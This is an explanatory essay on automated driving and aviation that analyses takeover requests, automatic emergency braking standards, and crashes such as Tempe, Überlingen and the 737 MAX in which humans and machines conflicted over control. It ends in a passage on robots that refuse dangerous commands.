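The United Nations counts 57 parties to Regulation 157, but carmakers are withdrawing Level 3 systems in Europe. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reports that BMW was dropping its system from the 7 Series in April 2026 and that Mercedes had shelved its own. BMW's system cost €6,000 and worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h, while the Mercedes system reached 95 km/h. heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reports that BMW blamed limited customer benefit and a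 lack of demand. S&P Global (2026) reports that Stellantis had shelved a Level 3 programme in 2025.

The replacements are Level 2 systems. BMW's costs €1,450 and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, as long as they keep watching the road. In November 2026, Mercedes won German approval for a system that assists the driver along a whole route, including city junctions (Ashby, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving*). The system goes on general sale in Germany in 2027.

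This makes commercial sense, but it changes what the driver has to do. The old BMW gave its driver at least ten seconds' notice in a traffic jam before it began to stop. The new one works at more than twice the speed, and its driver must be ready to act with no notice.

Mercedes has made the same change in the United States. WardsAuto reports that it dropped its plan for an updated Level 3 system in the 2026 S-Class and is working on a later version that will run at up to 81 mph. DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* describes a supervised system that will run at up to 85 mph.

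China is still moving towards Level 3. Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026) reports that the country granted its first conditional approvals in December 2025 and is working on a second batch. China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). The draft, described in Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026), required that if a driver ignored a request to take over, the car would move out of the way of traffic where possible and stop. A separate standard for supervised systems applies from January 2027.

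### Tempe, 2018: an alert with 0.2 seconds left

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

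| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It returns to "other" and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It recognises a bicycle in the car's path, and a one-second delay begins |
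| 0.2 | The delay ends, the car starts to slow and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up again about one second before it, and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier movements, so it could not work out that she was walking into the car's path. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they were worried about false alarms and wanted to allow time for the software to check the hazard or for the operator to take over. But the car gave the operator no alert during that second. The company had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

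At 44 mph, Uber's car needed about 24 metres to stop with hard braking, and it first detected the pedestrian about 110 metres away. It therefore had more than four seconds in which to begin braking and still stop. Even 1.2 seconds before impact, a machine that braked after a 0.2-second delay would have cut the impact speed to roughly 19 mph. An operator watching the road might well have stopped in time, and the NTSB found that the operator's failure to watch it was the probable cause of the crash. But Uber's system relied on her as the last line of defence and gave her only a fraction of a second's warning.

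### Anhui, 2025: a driver who responded within about a second

The second crash is harder to blame on inattention. On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province, with its Level 2 navigation assistance on. Roadworks had closed its side of the road and diverted traffic to the other carriageway. Xiaomi published the car's log a few days later.

| Time | What happened |
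|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The driver's assistance system is active at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | The car gives a mild distraction warning |
| 22:36:48 | It warns that the driver's hands are off the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | It warns of an obstacle ahead and starts to slow |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, turns the wheel about 22 degrees left and presses the brake to 31% |
| 22:44:26 | The wheel is about one degree right of centre, with the brake at 38% |
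| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits a concrete barrier |

The last speed the system confirmed before the impact was about 97 km/h. Three people died.

The log records time in whole seconds, so the intervals are approximate. The driver responded about a second after the warning, far faster than the 2.72-second average. This was still too late, because the car had only two to four seconds left, and stopping from 116 km/h takes about as much road as the car covers in two seconds at that speed. The driver also pressed the brake less than halfway. We can't know why, but we would expect this from someone who reacted before understanding how close the barrier was.

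The log comes from the manufacturer, which had an interest in how people read it, but it still reflects worse on Xiaomi's system than on the driver. A better driver might have noticed the roadworks earlier, but hardly anyone could have made good use of the system's warning.

US investigators have found a related weakness in BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system. In early 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night in two crashes that killed three people. In January 2025, NHTSA reported that the car's cruise control was designed to reduce false braking by not responding to stationary objects detected at long range when the car was travelling at 62 mph or more. At those speeds, the driver has to spot a stopped car without help, on roads where hands-free driving makes it easiest to stop looking.

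### Why watching makes people less ready

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable at it, then leave people to watch the machine and do the parts that could not be automated. People are bad at watching something that almost never goes wrong, and they lose the skill they will need when it does. Because they take over only when conditions are abnormal, they need more skill than before but have had less practice.

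Inagaki argues that supervising a Level 2 car reduces the driver's physical work but tends to increase the mental load. A driver who expects nothing to happen can't stay alert for long, and when something does happen, they have very little time to make sense of it from incomplete information.

A more reliable machine can therefore have a less reliable human backup without being more dangerous overall. In an invented example, a car fails once every 100 hours and its driver misses 5% of the failures, so one failure is missed every 2,000 hours. If engineers make failures ten times rarer and the driver grows so complacent that they miss 40%, one is missed every 2,500 hours. The journey is slightly safer even though the driver misses eight times the share of failures. If the driver missed 50%, the gain would vanish. Safety improves only if attention declines more slowly than reliability improves,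 and that can't be measured in an hour in a simulator.

### What the remedies gain

Driver monitoring is the most direct way to help people take control back sooner. The 2019 analysis suggests that a camera could save up to 1.3 seconds if it stops drivers from holding a phone, and up to 1.2 seconds if it stops them from closing their eyes. The savings may be smaller in practice, since a driver may ignore the warning or start again once it stops. The Xiaomi had warned its driver about distraction and later, less than eight minutes before the crash, about having hands off the wheel. Liang and colleagues note that cameras that track a driver's gaze work less well in poor light or when something blocks the view of the face. These cameras may also miss a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

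Earlier warnings help more, because drivers use up only a little of the extra time. In one study that Liang and colleagues list, giving drivers 15 seconds of warning instead of 3 increased the average takeover time by only one second, from 2.07 to 3.08, which left them about 11 more seconds to act. But drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm and ignore it. Making the warning audible is also cheap and seems to save more than a second over a visual signal alone.

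Liang and colleagues propose an adaptive budget for this reason. The car would predict how long the particular driver needs, then add a buffer. A driver reading in heavy traffic would get more notice than one watching an empty road. The idea is sensible, but researchers still have to establish how large the buffer should be for different drivers. The sensors also limit how much notice the car can give. If they detect a barrier only three seconds away, the driver gets at most three seconds, even if the car predicts that they need longer.

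A car can give its driver more time by slowing down. Inagaki suggests a two-stage handover, in which the car starts braking gently as soon as it foresees a problem and then asks the driver to take over. Suppose the car from the worked example is travelling at 30 m/s and is 300 metres from a place it can't handle. At constant speed it arrives in 10 seconds. If it slows by 1 m/s every second, it arrives after 12.7 seconds at 17.3 m/s, so the driver has over a quarter more time and any crash there would involve a third of the energy. If it slows by 2 m/s every second, it stops after 225 metres and nobody has to take over. These figures come from arithmetic, not a trial with drivers, and they don't account for the traffic behind. But Regulation 157 already allows a car to slow down during a takeover request, and this remedy depends less on the driver than the other three do.

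The wording of the request also matters. Inagaki compares several wordings for a car that predicts trouble in ten seconds. "I have switched off automatic driving" is likely to startle the driver, and hardly anyone could respond in time to "I am switching it off". If the car asks the driver to take over in ten seconds unless they refuse, they have time to prepare, but the car is out of control if they hesitate until the time runs out. Asking whether they can take over avoids that, provided the car can keep going safely if the answer is no.

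Practice had one of the larger effects in the 2019 analysis, making participants' second takeover a full second faster than their first. Both takeovers happened in the same session or in a repeat of the same scenario, so it is unclear how much of that gain would last six months, especially as resuscitation skills often fade sooner. A Level 3 car could give its driver regular practice by handing over control at every motorway exit, but the driver would be expecting those takeovers and would not be practising for an emergency.

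## How often does automatic emergency braking get it right?

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) can act without waiting for a driver to respond to a request, so it depends on the car judging the danger correctly. About 90% of new light vehicles built for the US market in 2022 had it, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). That makes AEB by far the most common form of machine takeover and the best source of evidence on how well machines judge emergencies.

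### How the car decides to brake

A camera, a radar or both measure how far away an obstacle is and how fast the gap is closing. The computer divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision. A car travelling at 30 m/s towards a stationary lorry 90 metres away will hit it in 90 ÷ 30 = 3 seconds. If the lorry is moving in the same direction at 20 m/s, the gap closes at 10 m/s and the time to collision is 9 seconds.

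As the time to collision falls, the car first warns the driver with a sound and a symbol. Some cars then brake gently, which slows the car a little and may alert the driver. If the driver still does nothing, the car brakes hard. If the driver brakes too lightly, the car adds the braking force still needed.

Even the warning can cause confusion over who is acting. Some cars display the word "BRAKE" to tell the driver to brake. Some drivers thought it meant the car was braking, and complained to the consumer organisation Consumer Reports that their car showed the word but did not stop. NHTSA suggests adding an exclamation mark to the word.

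The hardest decision is when to start braking. To stop in time from a speed v at a deceleration a, a car must start braking when the time to collision is at least v ÷ 2a, so the deadline for braking comes earlier as speed rises. A car that can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s² moves two metres in √(2 × 2 ÷ 5) ≈ 0.9 seconds at any speed, so the deadline for swerving stays the same. The table assumes a stationary obstacle and braking at 8 m/s², and leaves out the time the brakes and steering take to respond.

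| Speed | Last chance to stop by braking | Last chance to swerve |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h (25 mph) | 0.7 s before impact | 0.9 s before impact |
| 80 km/h (50 mph) | 1.4 s | 0.9 s |
| 100 km/h (62 mph) | 1.7 s | 0.9 s |
| 145 km/h (90 mph) | 2.5 s | 0.9 s |

At 40 km/h, the car can wait to brake until after the driver's last chance to swerve, so it will seldom interrupt a driver who planned to avoid the obstacle, much as the fighter jet's system seldom interrupts a pilot who can see the ground. At 100 km/h, the car has to brake about 0.8 seconds before the last chance to swerve, when an attentive driver may be about to change lanes. If it waits until the driver can no longer swerve, it will hit the obstacle. Most of the argument about the US standard is about this gap.

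### How a driver can cancel the braking

Carmakers commonly treat a hard press on the accelerator or a quick, firm turn of the wheel as a sign that the driver has seen the danger and has another plan. UN Regulation 152, the international standard for AEB in cars and vans, requires a way for the driver to interrupt the braking. The driver can do this through any positive action that shows they are aware of the emergency, such as pushing the accelerator to the floor or using the indicator.

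Neither the pedal nor the wheel is a reliable guide to what a driver wants. Someone who means to brake but hits the wrong pedal also presses the accelerator hard, and someone in a panic may wrench the wheel. Designers can set a high threshold, which protects the driver who has confused the pedals but makes the car resist one who is accelerating out of trouble. A low threshold has the opposite effect. Other clues can help, such as whether the indicator was already on or the next lane is clear. (The discussion of responsibility covers a verdict over a driver who overrode a car's control with the accelerator.)

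The US standard, FMVSS 127, does not specify what AEB must do when the driver steers to avoid a crash, so each manufacturer decides when a swerve should cancel the braking. NHTSA doubts that swerving is the safest choice, since it works only if another lane has enough room and the driver can control the car at that speed. The false-activation tests also don't show how AEB responds when the driver is accelerating, because the accelerator is released when the warning sounds or 2.1 seconds before the would-be collision, whichever is earlier.

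The two standards differ on whether a car may have an off switch for AEB. UN Regulation 152 allows one if it takes at least two deliberate actions to use and AEB comes back on every time the car starts. FMVSS 127 bans any control whose only purpose is to switch AEB off. Police vehicles are exempt from this ban because officers sometimes have to ram a suspect's car or drive in close formation. A car may also disable AEB automatically when the driver tows a trailer or fits a snowplough, if a warning light comes on.

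An off switch is of little use once a false activation has begun because, as Inagaki noted, an emergency brake operates for only a few seconds. It helps a driver who knows beforehand that the car is likely to misread something, such as a roof-mounted kayak that overhangs the windscreen. Carmakers used that example to argue for a switch. NHTSA (2024) responded to their petitions that a well-designed car would detect the kayak and adjust.

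Volkswagen submitted figures from more than 30,000 cars in Europe, covering over 12 million trips. Drivers switched AEB off more than ten times in only 0.2% of the cars (about 60), and they switched it off at all on fewer than 0.005% of trips (about 600). NHTSA was not persuaded, because roads and driving habits differ in the United States, but it offered no figures to show that Americans would use a switch much more. Volkswagen's figures suggest that an awkward off switch does little harm and that hardly anyone needs one.

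### How many crashes it prevents

IIHS estimated in 2020 that AEB cuts rear-end crashes by 50%, and in 2022 that it cuts pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27%. NHTSA cites both estimates. The United States had nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes in 2019, which killed 1,798 people and injured 574,000.

Automatic braking doesn't account for all of that 50%. Cars with AEB also warn their drivers, and some of those drivers will have braked in time themselves. People who choose a car with more safety equipment may also drive more carefully. But the estimates are for older systems, and newer ones perform much better on test tracks.

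They also had a low standard to meet. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to fit AEB to nearly all their US cars, vans and pickups. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now done so for the heaviest vehicles covered. To count, a system only had to slow the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car could pass the 25 mph test even if it hit the target at 15 mph. Neither test was faster than 25 mph, though most deaths and injuries happen in crashes above that speed.

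Track tests give a better idea of what happens at higher speeds and in the dark.

| Test | Cars that avoided every collision |
|---|---|
| Stationary car at up to 45 mph, NHTSA research in 2020 | 3 of 11 |
| Stationary car at 43 mph, IIHS, 2023 models | 10% |
| Stationary car at 43 mph, IIHS, 2024 models | 56% |
| Pedestrian by day, IIHS, 2023 models | 33 of 194 (17%) |
| Pedestrian at night, IIHS, 2023 models | 12 of 114 (11%) |

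The jump from 10% to 56% in one model year came as IIHS was replacing its original test with a harder one. Carmakers seem to build AEB to pass whichever test they face, so a poor result may reflect what the old test required more than what the technology can do. A car can also fail one of these tests despite braking hard enough to save a life.

The pedestrian results are more worrying. Only one system in nine avoided the dummy in every night-time test, and 77% of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. In preliminary government tests, 2025 car models still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

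### How often it brakes for nothing

There is no comparable estimate for false activations. NHTSA acknowledged in November 2024 that it had too little data to estimate how often they happen. Its forecast of the standard's benefits assumed that false activations would be as common as they are in existing cars.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) does sometimes activate falsely. Manufacturers have recalled cars because unexpected braking could cause the car behind to hit them. Some drivers have asked NHTSA to act, and it has opened several investigations. US car dealers told the regulator that false activations are a significant source of complaints, and cited a Consumer Reports survey in which only 59% of respondents were satisfied with their AEB. But complaints can't be used to calculate how often false activations happen, because many drivers never report a brief, harmless jolt, and a driver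 who didn't see a real hazard may report a correct intervention as a false one. If a car is hit from behind, the crash report may not show that AEB stopped it.

False activations can be very rare for each driver and still common across the country. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year and have 2.2 million rear-end crashes, or about one for every 1.4 million miles. If every car had AEB and it prevented half of these crashes, it would prevent one for every 2.7 million miles. The next table compares that rate with three hypothetical rates of false activation, for a driver who covers 12,000 miles a year.

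| False activations | One driver experiences | All US drivers experience | For each crash prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 100,000 miles | one every 8 years | 30 million a year | 27 |
| One per million miles | one every 83 years | 3 million a year | 2.7 |
| One per 10 million miles | one every 830 years | 300,000 a year | 0.27 |

In the middle row, most drivers would never experience a false activation and would probably think the system faultless. The country would still have three million needless interventions a year, and they would outnumber the crashes prevented because real emergencies are also rare. Under the cost model for braking and warning, the system may still be well worth having if few of those interventions cause a collision.

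Rare errors are also hard to find in testing. To be 95% confident that a car brakes falsely less than once in 100,000 miles, engineers would have to drive it about 300,000 miles without a false activation, or about three million miles to show a rate below one in a million.

FMVSS 127 has two tests for false activations. In one, the car drives at 50 mph over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, which some sensors can misread. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. The car passes if it adds no more than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to any braking by the driver. Consumer Reports wanted that limit lowered to zero. Regulation 152 also covers bends and turns, which NHTSA agrees matter on real roads but left out of its tests. NHTSA accepts that its two tests set only a minimum. A supplier group objected that manufacturers could program a car to pass any particular test, which is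 a fair criticism of the crash tests as well.

Designers can reduce false activations by having the car ignore uncertain detections, as Ford did with distant stationary objects in BlueCruise, but some of those detections will be of real obstacles.

### The dispute over the US standard

NHTSA issued FMVSS 127 in May 2024 because it thought the voluntary commitment was too weak. The standard requires AEB to brake for vehicles ahead at up to 90 mph and for pedestrians at up to 45 mph. In track tests, the car must avoid touching the vehicle ahead in every run, at up to 62 mph if the driver also brakes and up to 50 mph if the driver does nothing. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year.

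The standard doesn't test how well the car brakes between 62 and 90 mph. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, complained that the standard doesn't define what it means for AEB to "operate" at those speeds or when a crash is "imminent". NHTSA answered that the ordinary meanings were clear enough. Manufacturers therefore have a lot of freedom to decide when the car brakes on a fast motorway, where braking early is most likely to be a mistake.

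Carmakers objected most strongly to the rule that cars must avoid all contact in the tests. They argued that to avoid the last few miles per hour of impact, a car must brake earlier and on weaker evidence. Honda described a road that bends to the left with a car parked on the right. The parked car is briefly straight ahead, although a driver following the bend will miss it easily. AEB also has to predict what other people will do, though in most cases it doesn't have to predict its own driver's intentions. Toyota pointed out that AEB can't determine what the driver in front intends to do, and Volkswagen that a pedestrian may stop or step back.

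The Alliance also worried about rear-end collisions. In its simulation of a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle, a car had to react within about 0.35 seconds to pass the test. A human driver following it could not react that fast and might hit it from behind. At the edge of the permitted test tolerances, the car had only 0.15 seconds to react, which the Alliance thought was too short for any system. NHTSA checked the calculation, agreed that the test was stricter than it had intended, and corrected it.

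Otherwise the regulator largely held its position. It replied that a well-designed car could detect the shape of a bend, and that nobody had produced data showing that the standard would increase false activations. One of the six 2023 models it tested hit the car ahead in three of the five runs in which that car braked, at about 5 km/h or less, but avoided both the car ahead and the pedestrian in all the other tests. This model cost less than the market average, so the standard did not seem to require exotic equipment. The results are good evidence that manufacturers can meet the standard, but they do not show how often the same car would brake unnecessarily in a year of ordinary driving.

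Toyota and Volkswagen proposed allowing contact at up to 10 km/h (6.2 mph). NHTSA calculated that allowing this in the pedestrian tests would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 more moderate injuries, three more serious injuries and one more death a year. These would cost $179.1 million, or 4.9% of the standard's benefits to pedestrians. NHTSA could not calculate the exact loss for collisions between vehicles.

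Whether the ban on contact is worthwhile depends on how many false activations it would add, and that data is missing. Suppose that US cars make three million false activations a year and the ban adds 10%, or 300,000. If one in 100,000 of those extra activations seriously injured somebody, the ban would cause three serious injuries a year, as many as it prevents among pedestrians. If it added no false activations, it would be clearly worthwhile. NHTSA was right that carmakers had not shown there would be an increase, but it had not ruled one out.

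John Bozzella, president of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, called the regulator's reply "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers and raise prices without improving safety much. The Alliance challenged the standard in a federal appeals court on 17 January 2025 (*Petition for Review*, 2025). Three days later, the new Trump administration ordered agencies to review recent rules. The court put the case on hold that February at the government's request (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026).

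On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for large manufacturers to meet the standard from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected". The agency also asked for data on whether carmakers can comply, on false activations and on the dangers of unexpected braking, though in 2024 it had dismissed much of this concern as speculative. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal is published, and the 2029 deadline applies unless NHTSA finalizes the change.

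Safety groups oppose the delay. Cathy Chase, who leads Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, calls it unnecessary in *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), since carmakers already had more than five years to comply and 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. She also finds the delay hard to reconcile with the government's push to speed up driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking too.

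The 90% figure is weaker support than it seems, because slowing a car by 10 mph is much easier than stopping one travelling at 50 mph. The point about driverless cars is stronger, although a robotaxi can carry more expensive sensors than a family car. The estimate of 362 lives saved a year applies once every car on the road complies. Delaying the whole changeover by two years would therefore lead to about 2 × 362 = 724 more deaths, spread over the decades it takes to replace the old cars. The number would be lower if manufacturers improve their systems anyway, as they did between 2023 and 2024.

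Two more years would be easier to justify if NHTSA used them to measure false activations. Many cars could record each automatic stop, what the sensors detected, and whether another vehicle hit the car from behind. Carmakers, who argue that false activations will increase, are best placed to collect these records.

### Why braking says little about blocked steering

The record of automatic emergency braking supports letting a machine act first when the driver has failed to brake. The evidence is strongest for rear-end crashes at moderate speeds. It is weaker for crashes with pedestrians, particularly at night, and for crashes at motorway speeds, where the system has to decide whether to brake while the driver could still avoid the crash.

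This record is much harder to apply to commission cases, in which the machine would stop a driver from doing something. When AEB operates, the driver is usually doing nothing or already braking, so it rarely opposes a deliberate action. The closest case to a real conflict is a driver swerving just as the car brakes, and the US standard lets the manufacturer decide what happens then.

Crash statistics would also miss much of the harm done by a car that blocked its driver's steering. If the car prevented a safe lane change, the driver would be annoyed, but there would usually be no crash to count. If it prevented a swerve that would have avoided an obstacle, the police would record an ordinary collision. The US regulator is still asking for figures on needless interventions even for braking, which is the simpler case.

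## When human and machine disagree, who is right and who gives way?

A conflict over control is hardest to settle when human and machine are both acting but working toward different results. Such conflicts have led to airline accidents in different ways. Over southern Germany in 2002, a crew followed a human controller instead of its collision-avoidance computer, and 71 people died. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after software acting on false sensor readings kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

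### Überlingen, 2002: opposite orders from a controller and a computer

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near the town of Überlingen. Each had a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates the time until they are closest. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, at that height the system gives an alert when 48 seconds remain and an instruction to climb or descend when 35 remain. The two systems coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

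The pilots have to carry out the manoeuvre themselves. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) contrasts this with the fighter jet's ground-avoidance system, which flies the escape manoeuvre itself if the pilot does not respond.

Germany's air accident investigators reconstructed the last 50 seconds from the recorders in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

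| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS traffic alert | TCAS traffic alert |
| 43 | The controller begins an order to descend quickly | |
| 36 | The crew starts to descend, and TCAS issues an instruction to climb | TCAS issues an instruction to descend |
| 34 | | The crew switches off the autopilot and starts to descend |
| 33 | The copilot points out that TCAS "says" climb, and the instructor in command replies, "He is guiding us down" | |
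| 29 | The controller repeats the order | |
| 22 | | TCAS issues an instruction to descend faster |
| 13 | | The crew reports its descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS issues an instruction to climb faster | |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | |

The controller was alone in charge of the whole Zurich airspace and was walking between two radar screens ten feet apart. Maintenance work had disabled a visual collision warning and the telephones, so a German controller who saw the danger called three times but could not get through. When the Boeing's crew reported its descent, the Zurich controller was busy with another aircraft. He had described the Boeing as ahead and to the right of the Tupolev, when it was coming from the left.

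Either the controller's instruction or the computer's could have prevented the collision if both crews had acted on the same one, but one crew followed the controller and the other followed the computer. The aircraft met 1,110 feet below their original height. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing would have passed about 1,100 feet beneath it, and if it had climbed, the gap would have been larger. The controller's order would also have worked if the Boeing had stayed level.

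Both crews did what their airlines had taught them. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional aid. The Boeing operator's manual followed US guidance, which put TCAS first. The copilot who objected in the Tupolev had no official duties on that flight, and half a minute left little time for the repeated challenges that hospitals teach staff to make.

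TCAS also depended on its designers' optimistic assumption that a crew would reach a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds. The Boeing's crew obeyed promptly but took about 12 seconds to reach that rate after switching off the autopilot.

Much the same thing had happened in Japan 17 months earlier. A controller mixed up two flight numbers and ordered a Boeing 747 to descend. The 747's crew kept descending despite a TCAS instruction to climb, while the other aircraft descended as its own TCAS required. The crews could see each other's aircraft and swerved at the last moment. The 747's swerve seriously injured nine people on board.

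From November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, strengthened its procedures to emphasise that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Engineers then changed the system to cope with pilots who still manoeuvre the wrong way. Version 7.1, published in 2008, can reverse its instructions in more cases where both aircraft are climbing or both are descending.

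### The 737 MAX: an override that lasted five seconds

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to raise the nose when it was already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS relied on sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which draws on the preliminary accident reports, explains that a high reading from either of two sensors could activate MCAS when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

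MCAS then tilted the horizontal tail surface to lower the nose. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds after they released the switches.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. Once the flaps were up, MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds. The pilots raised it, and MCAS lowered it again. The pilots then extended the flaps, which kept MCAS inactive for almost two minutes. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each movement but did not fully reverse the last few, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

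Another crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After the tail surface made several unwanted movements, the captain used a pair of cutout switches to disconnect its motor. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost immediately, so he disconnected it again. The crew adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight and landed.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. After two MCAS activations, this crew also appears to have used the cutout switches. These switches stop MCAS from moving the tail further but do not return it to its earlier position, so the tail was still set to push the nose down and the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to fly level. Around 32 seconds before the crash, the flight recorder captured two brief electric adjustments to the tail,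 which suggests that the motor was connected again. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crash killed 157 people.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the tail, counter it at once and follow a procedure they had memorised. It tested this in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but left out the other effects of a failed sensor. On the three real flights, the captain's control column also shook and the crew had warnings about disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes, so they had a much harder problem to diagnose than the test pilots did. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from what Boeing had assumed, and recommended that manufacturers take account of every alert a fault might set off.

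After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual to instruct pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. Boeing then redesigned the software. According to Shepardson (2019), FAA deputy administrator Dan Elwell told Congress that the new MCAS could not operate if the sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more. It could also act only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. The sensors differed by far more than 5.5 degrees on both accident flights, so the 5.5-degree limit alone would have kept MCAS inactive.

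### Why neither side can always have priority

A rule that pilots must obey the machine would have saved the people over Überlingen, but it would have required the 737 MAX crews to let MCAS push the nose down. Those crews could have overridden MCAS under a rule that the human always prevails, but that rule would not have prevented the Überlingen collision, because the Tupolev's crew was already following a human controller's instruction.

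There was more reason to trust TCAS than MCAS. TCAS got its information directly from the other aircraft, and the two aircraft's computers had coordinated their instructions. The controller did not know what those instructions were. MCAS acted on one sensor while another gave a completely different reading. Regulators accordingly gave TCAS priority over controllers but limited MCAS's power over pilots.

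A pilot with five seconds to respond usually can't work out whether TCAS or the controller has the better information. "Follow TCAS" is a useful rule because somebody has compared the two beforehand. The rule will sometimes be wrong, for example if another aircraft transmits a false altitude. It is still justified if such errors are rarer than controllers' mistakes in the situations where TCAS intervenes, since by then the controller has usually failed to keep the aircraft apart.

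### What a machine needs to know before it overrules someone

A machine that overrules a person needs reliable information about the surroundings, and often about what the person intends and whether they are fit to act. Engineers can check one sensor against another, as Boeing eventually did, but they have no comparable way to check a guess about someone's intention.

Inagaki imagines a driver on a dark road whose car warns of an obstacle ahead. The driver can't see one and keeps going. The driver may have decided that the warning is false, may not have heard it or may have fallen ill, but in each case the car detects the same unpressed brake pedal. Inagaki thinks the car may have to brake anyway, which is reasonable because a machine can often brake without knowing why the person hasn't. Steering without knowing the driver's reasons is much riskier, because a driver who holds a steady course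 may be avoiding something in the next lane.

A lack of steering is also ambiguous. If a car with lane-keeping support detects that its driver has hardly steered for a while, the driver may be complacent, too reliant on the system, or drowsy. One option Inagaki considers is to give the steering back to get the driver involved again. This could help a bored driver, but the car would leave the road if the driver were asleep.

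Incapacity is also hard to detect, as the unreliable drowsiness sensors and the false announcement over Colorado suggest. Even a good detector would raise many false alarms, because so few drivers lose consciousness. Suppose one driver in 100,000 loses consciousness during an hour of driving, and a camera detects 95% of these cases but wrongly flags one fit driver in 1,000. The camera would then raise about 105 false alarms for every correct one.

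1. Among ten million drivers, 100 lose consciousness, and the camera detects 95 of them.
2. It also flags about 10,000 fit drivers, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.
3. The car then asks each flagged driver to press a button, and 99% of the fit ones do so in time.
4. About 100 fit drivers and 95 unconscious ones have not responded, so the car would be right to take over nearly half the time.

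These invented numbers show how much a car can gain by asking. To do as well without asking, the camera would need to produce about one-hundredth as many false alarms. But asking takes several seconds, which a car can spare on an open road but not just before a crash. The fighter jet's system avoids the problem by waiting until the last moment.

### Robots that refuse, like guide dogs

Trainers teach guide dogs intelligent disobedience, which means refusing a command that would endanger the handler, such as an order to step into the road when a car is coming. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) argues that robots should be able to do the same, because an assistant that always obeys is limited by what the person giving the orders knows.

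Mirsky and Peter Stone proposed a five-step model for such a robot in 2021. For a robot guiding a blind person to a shop, the steps might be as follows.

1. The robot has a standing goal, to keep the person safe.
2. It interprets the immediate goal, to reach the shop.
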